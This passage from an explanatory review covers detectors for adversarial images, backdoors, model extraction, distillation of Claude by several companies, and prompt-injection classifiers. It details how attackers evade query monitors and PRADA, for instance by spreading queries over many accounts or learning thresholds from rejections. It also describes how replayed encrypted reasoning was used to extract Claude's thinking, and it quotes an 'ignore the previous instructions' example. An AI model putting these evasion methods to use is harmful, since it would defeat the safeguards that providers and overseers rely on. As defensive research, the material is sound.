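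They advised designers to use the strongest known attacks, to attack their own detector with full knowledge of how it works, and to test it on harder images than digits. They also asked designers to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, since accuracy alone can hide many false alarms. Finally, they asked designers to publish their code, because they could not get it for seven of the ten detectors and had to rebuild those seven themselves. Researchers have since run into much the same problem with defenses for language models.

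### Detection and classification are almost equally hard

Carlini and Wagner's results left open whether a later detector might succeed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting a manipulated image is closer in difficulty to working out what it originally showed than it seems. Many researchers had thought a later detector might succeed because detection seemed easier.

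The proof treats a detector as a classifier that can either name a class or reject the image. The detector is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. The theorem is that anyone who has such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x.

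Suppose an attacker changes an image x into y, which is at most ε/2 away. The new classifier runs the detector on y and, if the detector accepts it, returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects y, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of y for an image z that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for z.

The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of y and the detector accepts x. It may find a different image, but by the triangle inequality

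d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So z lies within the distance at which the detector is robust. Since the detector also accepted z, its label for z must be correct. The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Nobody could run this classifier. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by up to four brightness levels in either direction gives about 10^2,931 images to check. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a practical way to turn a detector into a classifier.

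The theorem doesn't prove that detection is impossible either. People easily recognize slightly altered photographs, so robust classification must be possible. The theorem also doesn't apply to a detector that catches only careless attackers, which may still be worth having but isn't robust in the theorem's sense. Finally, the proof requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for stickers and patches on an image doesn't.

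Tramèr provides a way to check claims that sound too good. A detector that is robust at distance ε implies a classifier that is robust at ε/2, and researchers know a good deal about how accurate robust classifiers are. One CIFAR-10 detector's published results implied a classifier with at least 75% accuracy at a distance where the best robust classifier reached 30%. Tramèr compared 14 published detectors this way, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any in existence. Feature squeezing was one of the 12, though by a smaller margin, with an implied accuracy of at least 67% on ImageNet when the best robust classifier reached 54%.

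The implied classifier is allowed unlimited computing time, so perhaps it should do better than practical ones, and Tramèr admits that nobody has ruled this out. But the evidence at the time suggested that robust classifiers were limited by training data rather than computing power, and the construction uses no extra data. Most of the designers had also tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, which is a much more ordinary explanation for the high scores. The reduction also works in the other direction, from classifiers to detectors, and the few defenses with mathematical guarantees fit it well. The best guaranteed classifier was right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at one distance, and a guaranteed detector reached 37% at twice that distance.

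So detection does give the defender something, roughly a doubling of the distance the attacker has to cover. It doesn't remove the underlying difficulty.

### How researchers test image detectors now

Several recent papers include the test that Carlini and Wagner asked for. *USAD* (2026), which describes a statistical detector, includes an attack with full access to both the classifier and the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), on moving a detector from one neural network to another, uses attacks that try to fool the classifier and avoid the detector at the same time. It explains that such adaptive attacks can often bypass detectors that seem reliable against other attacks.

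Another common test is to train a detector on one attack and try it on others. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on one attack and tests it on four others without retraining. It also separately tests attacks aimed at the detector. *FeatureLens* (2025), which reduces each image to 51 measurements of features such as edges and texture, also covers attacks the detector wasn't trained on. Testing on unfamiliar attacks is useful because a defender can't know which attack is coming. It is weaker evidence than testing with an adaptive attack, though, because the unfamiliar attacks weren't designed to get past the detector.

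Reporting of false alarms has also improved. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a false positive rate of 2%. However, half of its test images are attacks, so the share of alarms that are real is higher than it would be if attacks were rare. If one image in 1,000 were an attack and the detector caught every one, about 20 of every 21 alarms would be false.

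Detection remains difficult despite better testing. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) says detection may be as hard as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed. It also recommends that researchers report how often their attacks succeed, so that readers don't think a detector is strong when it was only tested against weak attacks.

### Watching the whole series of queries

The most dangerous attackers in these tests could inspect the model. Someone attacking a commercial service usually can't, so they have to submit images and learn from the answers. A typical attack of this kind starts with one picture, changes it slightly, checks the answer and repeats, often thousands of times. Each picture may look harmless on its own, but the series is suspicious because ordinary users seldom send thousands of nearly identical images.

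Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, argued that defenders should use this advantage. Their monitor compared each query with earlier ones from the same account and banned the account when the queries were too similar. However, a banned attacker could open another account and continue the attack.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) built Blacklight, a monitor that compares queries from all accounts together. Storing and comparing millions of pictures would be far too slow, so Blacklight reduces each one to a short fingerprint. It rounds the brightness values coarsely, which removes tiny changes, and lays them out in one long row. It then runs every stretch of 20 neighboring values (50 for larger images) through a hash function, which turns data into a number that nobody can practically convert back. A CIFAR-10 image yields 3,053 of these numbers,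 and Blacklight keeps the 50 largest as the fingerprint.

Changing one value in the picture affects only the 20 runs that contain it, so nearly identical pictures share most of their fingerprint, while unrelated pictures share almost none. Blacklight rejects a query if more than 25 of its 50 numbers match those of any earlier query. The hashes include a secret random value, so an attacker can't calculate a picture's fingerprint in advance. Fingerprints for a million queries take up about 2 gigabytes, and the defender can clear them once a day.

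Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four classifiers. It detected every attack before the attack finished, usually within two to seven queries, and flagged fewer than 0.1% of legitimate images. When it rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This improves on detectors that examine one image at a time, because it catches the attacker while they are still searching for an image that works.

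Blacklight's false positive rate would probably be higher in practice, though, because Li and colleagues measured it on standard test collections, in which nearly every picture is different. A security camera that sends a frame every second, or a customer who uploads the same document three times, would produce the kind of similarity that Blacklight treats as an attack.

Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight against adaptive attackers who added noise to their queries, rotated and shifted them, or took larger steps. Blacklight still caught every attack that succeeded. An attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the daily reset would have needed about three years. They argued that evasion was extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible, because the attacker's images have to stay close to the original and therefore to one another.

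### How attackers got past the query monitors

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) defeated Blacklight and three similar monitors in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. They did this by exploiting the monitors' rejections. An attacker who sees which queries a monitor rejects can estimate how different the pictures need to be from one another, and then keep them just different enough to be accepted.

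Feng and colleagues used this idea to strengthen six existing attacks. For every combination of image collection and monitor they tested this way, at least one of the six succeeded at least 99% of the time. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, the best attack's success rate rose from 0% to 99%. Some attacks improved less, and one reached only 38% against Blacklight on ImageNet, but an attacker can choose the best one. Ordinary attacks spread over a few accounts were enough to beat the monitor that Chen, Carlini and Wagner had designed, and the quickest needed only two accounts.

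The monitors made attacks only slightly more expensive. One attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier took about 1,500 queries with Blacklight in place, compared with 900 on an undefended model. At the prices commercial services charged, the extra queries cost the attacker from under $1 to about $18.

Making the monitor stricter did not stop the attacks. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Running Blacklight together with another monitor didn't stop the attacks either. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the trade-off between detection and false positives mathematically and derives upper limits on how many attacks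 monitors of this type can detect. A threshold that separates an attacker's queries from honest ones is harder to set when the service's honest queries are similar to each other.

Newer monitors have done better. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports catching all six of the strengthened attacks within about three queries on average and cutting their success rate to zero. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links each query to the most similar earlier one and examines the pattern of links. The reviewers' summary printed with it describes the method as robust against adaptive attacks. These results are stronger evidence than a test with fixed attacks, because Feng and colleagues designed their attacks to adjust to the monitor being tested. But the results mostly show resistance to one adaptive strategy.

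Researchers were still publishing new attacks and detectors in 2026. In January, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presented an attack whose randomized version avoids producing the matching fingerprints that Blacklight looks for. Blacklight caught the competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time. In June, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) described another monitor. The attack by Feng and colleagues still succeeds against it, but only by adding a lot of noise to the picture. The paper argues that any adaptive attack would need similar amounts of noise and would therefore be ineffective in practice.

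That may be right, but Li and colleagues made a similar argument for Blacklight in 2020, and that argument held for three years. Visible noise also matters only if somebody looks at the picture, and a service that checks millions of uploads automatically may never show them to a person.

Query monitors also miss attacks prepared on a substitute model. An attacker can train the substitute, create the adversarial example on it, and send the finished picture to the real service once, so there is no series of similar queries to detect. Both Li and colleagues and Feng and colleagues leave this attack to other defenses. Training the substitute may take many queries to the real service, but those queries needn't resemble one another, so monitoring for copying is a different problem.

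### Blending images to find a backdoor

Backdoors require a different kind of detector because the attacker has altered the model as well as the image. For example, a backdoored traffic sign classifier might label any picture as a speed limit sign if it has a small yellow square, the trigger, in one corner. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss the backdoor because their pictures don't contain the square.

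*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed checking each picture as it arrives. The system blends the picture with several others and has the classifier label each blend. When a clean stop sign is blended with a truck, a face or a yield sign, the labels vary because each blend shows something different. If the picture contains the yellow square, the label stays "speed limit" whatever the picture is blended with.

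STRIP measures this with entropy, a standard gauge of uncertainty, defined as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ for class probabilities pᵢ. In an invented example, a blend that scores 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has an entropy of about 1.56 bits, while one that scores 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has about 0.16. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the picture if the average is unusually low. Unlike feature squeezing, which raises an alarm when a small disturbance changes the classifier's answer too much, STRIP raises one when a large disturbance changes it too little.

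The method depends on a trigger that works on almost any picture, even after blending, and on an attacker who hasn't prepared for it. Gao and colleagues tested some adaptive attacks themselves, but *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) soon described a backdoor that gave pictures with the trigger much the same range of entropy as clean ones, so no threshold could separate them. Backdoor detectors face a difficulty that image detectors don't, because whoever plants a backdoor also controls some of the training and can adjust how the model responds to blended pictures before the defender receives it.

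## Detecting attempts to copy a model through its own interface

An attacker who trains a substitute model to practice attacks on has also made a rough copy of the original, and often the copy is all the attacker wants. Copying a model's abilities this way can take far less time and money than developing them independently. Individual requests look harmless, so to detect copying, a developer has to examine how the requests relate to one another and what connects the accounts that send them.

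### Distances between queries

In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues proposed what they believed was the first general method for detecting the extraction of a neural network. Most of the attacks they tested started with a small set of real pictures. The attacker got the target classifier to label these, trained a rough copy on the labeled pictures, used the copy to alter the pictures to make them more informative, and sent the altered versions to the target too. PRADA looks for the switch from real pictures to altered ones.

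For each picture a client sends, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier picture from the same client that the classifier put in the same class. To save memory, it compares each new picture with only a growing selection of the earlier ones. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and Juuti and colleagues expected an honest client's distances to roughly follow one too.

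The distances between an attacker's queries look different from an honest client's because the attacker controls them. One attack makes each new picture by lightening or darkening every pixel of an earlier one by a tenth of the brightness range. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit change by the full step, the new picture lies √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8 from the earlier one, whatever digit it shows. Hundreds of such pictures produce a spike in the distribution of distances, where an honest client would have a smooth curve.

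Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that are over three standard deviations from the mean and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic for the rest:

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and the aᵢ are constants based on what a normal sample of that size should look like. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve and drops as the fit worsens. PRADA flags the client when W falls below a threshold δ.

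Two invented samples of five distances show how W behaves, though PRADA uses larger samples. For a sample of five, the constants are −0.6646, −0.2413, 0, 0.2413 and 0.6646. Distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give W = 0.99, while 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 and 6 give W = 0.55, which is far below any threshold that Juuti and colleagues used.

On the digit classifier, with δ at 0.95 or 0.96, PRADA detected all three attacks tested and raised no false alarms. It detected two after 120 to 140 queries, soon after the attacker switched to altered pictures at query 100. In the third attack, the attacker changed method only after 5,000 queries, and PRADA detected it at query 5,560.

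A classifier for traffic signs was harder to protect. With δ at 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. At 0.94, it caught all four, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. That figure excludes one kind of legitimate client, a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. These pictures form tight clusters, so the distances between them are far from a bell curve, and the stricter threshold produced many false alarms. Juuti and colleagues conceded that PRADA might not be reliable in every setting.

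### Why extra accounts defeat it

An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add useless queries so that the distances between queries fit a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take three to ten times as many queries as the attack itself. For example, one attack on the digit classifier used 1,600 queries and would have needed another 14,274 to stay hidden. They considered these estimates a lower limit because they calculated the distances the attacker needed without making pictures to match, and simple methods such as adding random noise to a picture didn't fool the detector.

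Opening more accounts is a much easier way to evade PRADA. Unlike Blacklight, which compares queries from all clients, PRADA keeps a separate record for each client and doesn't test a client until it has recorded more than 100 distances between that client's queries. The attacker could send the same 1,600 queries from 16 accounts, 100 from each, and PRADA would never run the test.

Later attackers also copied models without using altered pictures. The KnockoffNets attack queries a classifier with ordinary pictures of unrelated things. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on a newer defense, simulated this attack by sending pictures of clothing to a classifier trained on digits, and concluded that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting this kind of copying. PRADA detects one way of making pictures, which attackers don't need to use to copy a model.

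### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Companies that copy language models can combine both tricks by asking ordinary questions from thousands of accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this, with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer who uses Claude every day might also reach.

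Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services, which resell access to American models. These services spread the requests across large networks of accounts, both on Anthropic's own interface and on cloud platforms that offer Claude. When Anthropic bans an account, the service replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

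An example prompt from Anthropic tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data, with complete reasoning. Any business might send this, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Someone collecting training data wants a great many examples of a few valuable abilities, so their requests are less varied than those of honest customers as a group.

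The content of some requests also suggested that they were meant for training. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, a task useful for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its output. They also gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the step-by-step reasoning that might have led to it. Such reasoning is good training material, but a person who already has the answer seldom needs it.

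Other clues came from the accounts rather than the prompts. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three, with over 150,000 exchanges, but its accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot's campaign was larger, with over 3.4 million exchanges, and used hundreds of accounts of different types that reached Claude by different routes. Anthropic found that this variety made the accounts harder to recognize as one operation. Varying the accounts apparently hides an attack much better than sending fewer requests.

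MiniMax's campaign, the largest at over 13 million exchanges, was the only one Anthropic caught before the company behind it had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch is suspicious mainly because so many supposedly separate accounts made it together, since many honest customers also try a new model on its first day. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 13 million exchanges had already taken place when it noticed the campaign.

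### From a group of accounts to a named company

Linking accounts to each other doesn't identify who is behind them, especially when access goes through a reseller. Anthropic attributed each campaign with what it called high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Anthropic used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers at the company. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Diagnosis here relied on much the same kind of evidence as in an ordinary break-in, and the model's inputs and outputs alone would probably not have been enough.

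Outsiders can't check most of this evidence because it is in private records. A second company, OpenAI, has given it some support. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. But OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek, so its account isn't disinterested.

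### Requests from real customers

The campaigns grew after the February disclosure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes further distillation to seven Chinese companies and gives figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Writing out reasoning to train the Qwen models |
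| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Answering Moonshot's own customers, with some answers saved for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Answering DeepSeek's own customers, and recovering hidden reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Cleaning up captured reasoning and grading answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replaying customers' sessions to produce training data |

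Alibaba's campaign should have been among the easier ones to recognize. It added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before answering, so even a simple signature could have matched it. At its peak, it also sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. The campaign was harder to stop, because when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the two pools had also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account didn't necessarily belong to one company.

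Moonshot's relay must have been much harder to detect from the content of its requests. Over ten days, the company forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts and presented the answers as the work of its own Kimi model. That is about 55 requests per account, fewer than PRADA would need to run its first test. Because real people wrote the requests for their own purposes, the requests would also have lacked the repetition and narrow focus that Anthropic had described in February. Anthropic could still have examined the accounts, their connections and the surrounding metadata.

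Some companies may not need to send requests of their own. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concluded that the service was meant to collect users' exchanges. Anthropic might notice an unauthorized reseller, but it can't tell from a genuine user's question whether someone will later sell the answer.

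### Advice from three US agencies

In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

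The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, months after R1 came out. That part of the list can't be accurate as written, though the broader accusation may still be right.

The agencies describe several ways of avoiding detection besides the proxy services. Companies send requests through third-party aggregators, which automatically obscure information about the user. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. When a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another. They also check the quality of the answers to see whether the provider has started to interfere with them.

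The agencies recommended three measures. One is to monitor prompts, accounts and networks for abnormal activity, such as accounts that use far more than expected for their subscription, new accounts that immediately run at the maximum, and traffic on a scale that only a large organization would need. These are anomaly rules in the style of Denning's 1987 model, and each can flag innocent activity. For example, a startup that has just launched a popular product may open an account and reach its limit the same day.

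Another recommendation is to correlate activity across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. A campaign that sends a modest number of requests to each of five providers may stand out only when the providers combine their records.

The third is to alter the answers subtly when a provider suspects distillation, to make them less useful as training data. A slightly worse answer reveals less about the monitor than a refusal does, because attackers can learn a monitor's limits by seeing which queries it rejects, as Feng and colleagues found with image classifiers. But the agencies also report that the companies test for such changes. A wrongly suspected customer would probably not run such tests and would receive worse answers without any error message.

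### Protecting the reasoning

Anthropic has increasingly tried to make the copied material less useful, as well as to find the people who copy it. Its main concern is reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls these traces a prime target because they show how a model arrives at an answer. A model trained to copy another can learn more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. Developers therefore usually hide the full traces from users.

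Claude's interface returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form. In a conversation with several turns, the customer's software sends the encrypted text back with each new request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited this by saving the encrypted reasoning, starting a new session, and getting Claude to write it out in full. They didn't have to break the encryption because Anthropic's servers decrypted the text.

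Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking* describes the countermeasure. The interface now checks that encrypted reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. A developer can choose instead to have the reasoning dropped and the model answer without it. Anthropic first applied the check to accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the check covers every account.

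Several of the newest models can read a piece of saved reasoning only when the account that produced it, or a linked account, submits it. Distillers who are banned therefore can't take their saved reasoning to a new account and continue there.

The check stops a particular operation for everyone, so it doesn't need to tell attackers from customers, and an attacker gains nothing by looking ordinary. It also affects honest developers, some of whom edit earlier turns for good reasons, such as shortening a long conversation to save space or changing the available tools halfway through. Anthropic has added approved ways to do both, but developers have to adapt their software to use them. Those who let the interface drop the reasoning in the meantime may have to pay for considerably more output tokens.

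### Classifiers, bans and bills

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) describes how these restrictions fit with the company's other defenses. The second part of these defenses is a two-stage classifier that looks for requests meant to extract reasoning, directly or indirectly. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French news article, teams inside and outside the company attacked the classifier, and Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses they found. Among other requests, the classifier blocks those that ask Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language.

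Attackers do this kind of testing too. Anthropic's September report describes a company that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Most failed, and the company then ran a larger campaign with the ones that had worked. This is an adaptive attack in practice, and the few successes in such a test matter most for a classifier that has to refuse almost every attempt.

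KultureGeek reports that since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, so that repeated attempts cost money. It charges only where it says the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, 10 million legitimate requests could produce up to 10,000 wrongful blocks, and some of those customers would also be charged. If one request in 1,000 were an extraction attempt and the filter caught them all, up to half of the blocked requests could be legitimate.

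The third part is acting against the accounts. Anthropic tries to trace groups of proxy accounts to an organization before acting, instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require users to prove their identity if it suspects resale or access from an unsupported country. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign.

Two hours is fast for an investigation that has to connect many accounts, but at the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, about 250,000 exchanges would go through in that time, more than Anthropic counted in DeepSeek's whole campaign in February. A ban also can't recover answers the attacker has already saved. The owner of a stolen password can make it useless by changing it, but nothing comparable exists for training data on someone else's computer.

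### The estimate of 90 to 99%

Anthropic estimates, from what it calls early evidence, that the new methods have cut the data distillers harvest, measured in reasoning tokens, by around 90 to 99%, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The range is wide, since ten times as much data gets out at 90% as at 99%.

Anthropic can count only the extracted tokens it recognizes as extraction, so its estimate of the reduction is right only if it still notices about the same share as before. Suppose distillers used to extract 100 units of reasoning and Anthropic noticed all of it. If it now counts 1 unit but notices only a tenth of the extraction, the real figure is 10, and the reduction is 90% instead of 99%. Attackers who adapt to new defenses are likely to become harder to notice, so the estimate would tend to overstate how well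 the defenses work.

Much of the reduction is probably real. The check on edited conversations blocks the replay method whether or not anyone identifies the person using it. Zhipu also eventually gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, after that model's cybersecurity safeguards degraded the results.

But Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. As KultureGeek also points out, distillers may take less from one developer's protected models partly because they have moved to other targets. The classifier covers only some of Anthropic's models. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defenses.

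The estimate also doesn't show how much less the copies will learn. Anthropic's own experiments found that distillation can improve a model significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A tenth of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 15 million, close to the total for all three companies in February. This comparison is rough because exchanges and reasoning tokens are different units, but it suggests that a 90% cut could still leave a determined company with enough data to improve its model significantly.

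### Attack or breach of terms

Some of this may not deserve to be called an attack. Distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic agrees that developers legitimately use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In February, it complained that the three companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) described the dispute as one over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. AI developers have also trained models on huge collections of other people's writing, often over the objections of authors and publishers. KultureGeek mentions the $1.5 billion settlement Anthropic reached over pirated books, and sees a tension between that history and the company's efforts to stop competitors from reusing its outputs.

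The case for calling distillation an attack is strongest where the companies or their suppliers committed fraud. Anthropic describes accounts opened with false identities and stolen payment cards, and others that used stolen access credentials. These thefts harm people who have nothing to do with the dispute. Anthropic also argues that a copied model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without them. That is a reason to stop distillation, but it applies equally to a company that uses its real name and pays for its access. Buying transcripts from a data vendor, as SenseTime did, looks more like a matter for a dispute over who may sell them.

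The published details of the campaigns come largely from Anthropic and the US agencies, and the accused companies' side is mostly missing. Reuters asked Z.ai about Anthropic's October report and got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times.

Two people can send Claude the same request, word for word, and receive the same answer, which one uses at work and the other adds to a training set. To detect distillation, the provider therefore has to find out who the customer is and what they plan to do with the answer, whereas the bytes of a software exploit are suspicious whoever sends them.

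### What the provider has to know about its customers

Linking accounts means collecting and comparing payment details, internet addresses, and the timing and wording of requests. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. The account data covers honest customers too, because nobody can tell which accounts belong to a campaign before comparing them. People who use a reseller or a privacy service for legitimate reasons are especially likely to resemble part of a proxy network, and may have to provide identity documents to keep their access.

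The September report shows that an investigation can reveal a lot about people who never chose to deal with Anthropic. In requests that Moonshot had forwarded, Anthropic found surveillance footage that a user had loaded to analyze one person's movements, and an engineer's working passwords for systems at several large Chinese companies. These users thought they were talking to Kimi, but DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had exposed their customers' data by passing it on, and Anthropic saw it when investigating the traffic.

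Closer monitoring might have revealed the relays sooner, but it would have meant inspecting more of those conversations. Some customers avoid such inspection by using services that keep no record of prompts or answers. This protects confidential work but leaves nothing to review afterwards. In another case in the same report, a platform for life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude sent its requests through such a service to hide their content.

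## Prompt-injection detectors tested on realistic traffic

Prompt-injection detectors inspect text for an attacker's instructions before the model reads it. Companies and researchers have published many of these detectors, often with excellent scores on their own tests. Several studies in 2026 tested them on material closer to what a working system handles. Many of the detectors missed most of the attacks, raised more false alarms than anyone could examine, or did both.

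### A score and a threshold

A typical detector is a classifier, a small language model trained on thousands of texts labeled as attacks or harmless. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Software blocks the text or raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold, which is usually 0.5 by default.

In the earlier example of an email with a hidden instruction, the assistant's software would send each message to the detector before the model read it. With invented numbers, the attacker's message might score 0.80 and a newsletter 0.02. A harmless note from the IT department that begins "ignore the previous instructions about the printer" might score 0.70. Blocking every message that scores above 0.5 would stop the attack but also the IT note, while a threshold of 0.9 would let both through. A threshold of 0.75 would work here because the attack happens to score higher than the note, but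 across thousands of messages the scores of attacks and harmless messages overlap.

Another option is to ask a general-purpose language model whether the text contains an attack, which researchers call using the model as a judge. A judge needs no special training and can take the user's request into account, which helps when the same sentence would be fine in one task and suspicious in another.

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge built on the large model GPT-5.5 with two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta. At the default threshold, the judge missed 17% of attacks, while both classifiers missed over 90%. All three wrongly flagged between 10% and 14% of harmless inputs. The judge took about 3.9 seconds per input and the classifiers about 0.044 seconds. Some of that difference is network delay, because the judge ran on a provider's servers.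 An agent that reads 20 documents one after another would wait more than a minute for the judge and less than a second for a classifier. The agent's operator would also pay to run a large model on every document.

### How rare attacks make most alarms false

Error rates alone don't tell an analyst how many alarms will be real. Suppose a system handles N requests, and a share b of them, the base rate, are attacks. There are N × b attacks, and the detector flags a fraction TPR (the true positive rate) of them. There are N × (1 − b) harmless requests, and it flags a fraction FPR (the false positive rate) of those. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is the true alarms divided by all alarms. N cancels out, which leaves

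precision = TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)).

The same relationship is easier to use as a ratio:

true alarms / false alarms = (TPR / FPR) × b / (1 − b).

The ratio of false alarms to true ones depends on how well the detector separates attacks from harmless requests and on how common each is in the traffic. If the detector is 75 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless request, but harmless requests are 999 times as common, false alarms outnumber true ones by about 13 to 1.

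Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example was a small site whose computers produce a million audit records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records, so b is 0.00002. A detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of them at that rate, precision falls to 58%. If it catches all of them but the false positive rate rises to 0.1%, precision falls to about 2%. When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms therefore matters much more than catching the last few intrusions.

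Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a person would tolerate. Nobody had studied this for intrusion detection, so he relied on research about operators in places like power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most people would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false.

### Fourteen thousand alarms a day

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) assembled 40,479 distinct prompts, trained three prompt-injection detectors on part of the collection, and tested them alongside four released by other developers. Their best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test prompts. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect. However, 53% of those test prompts were attacks.

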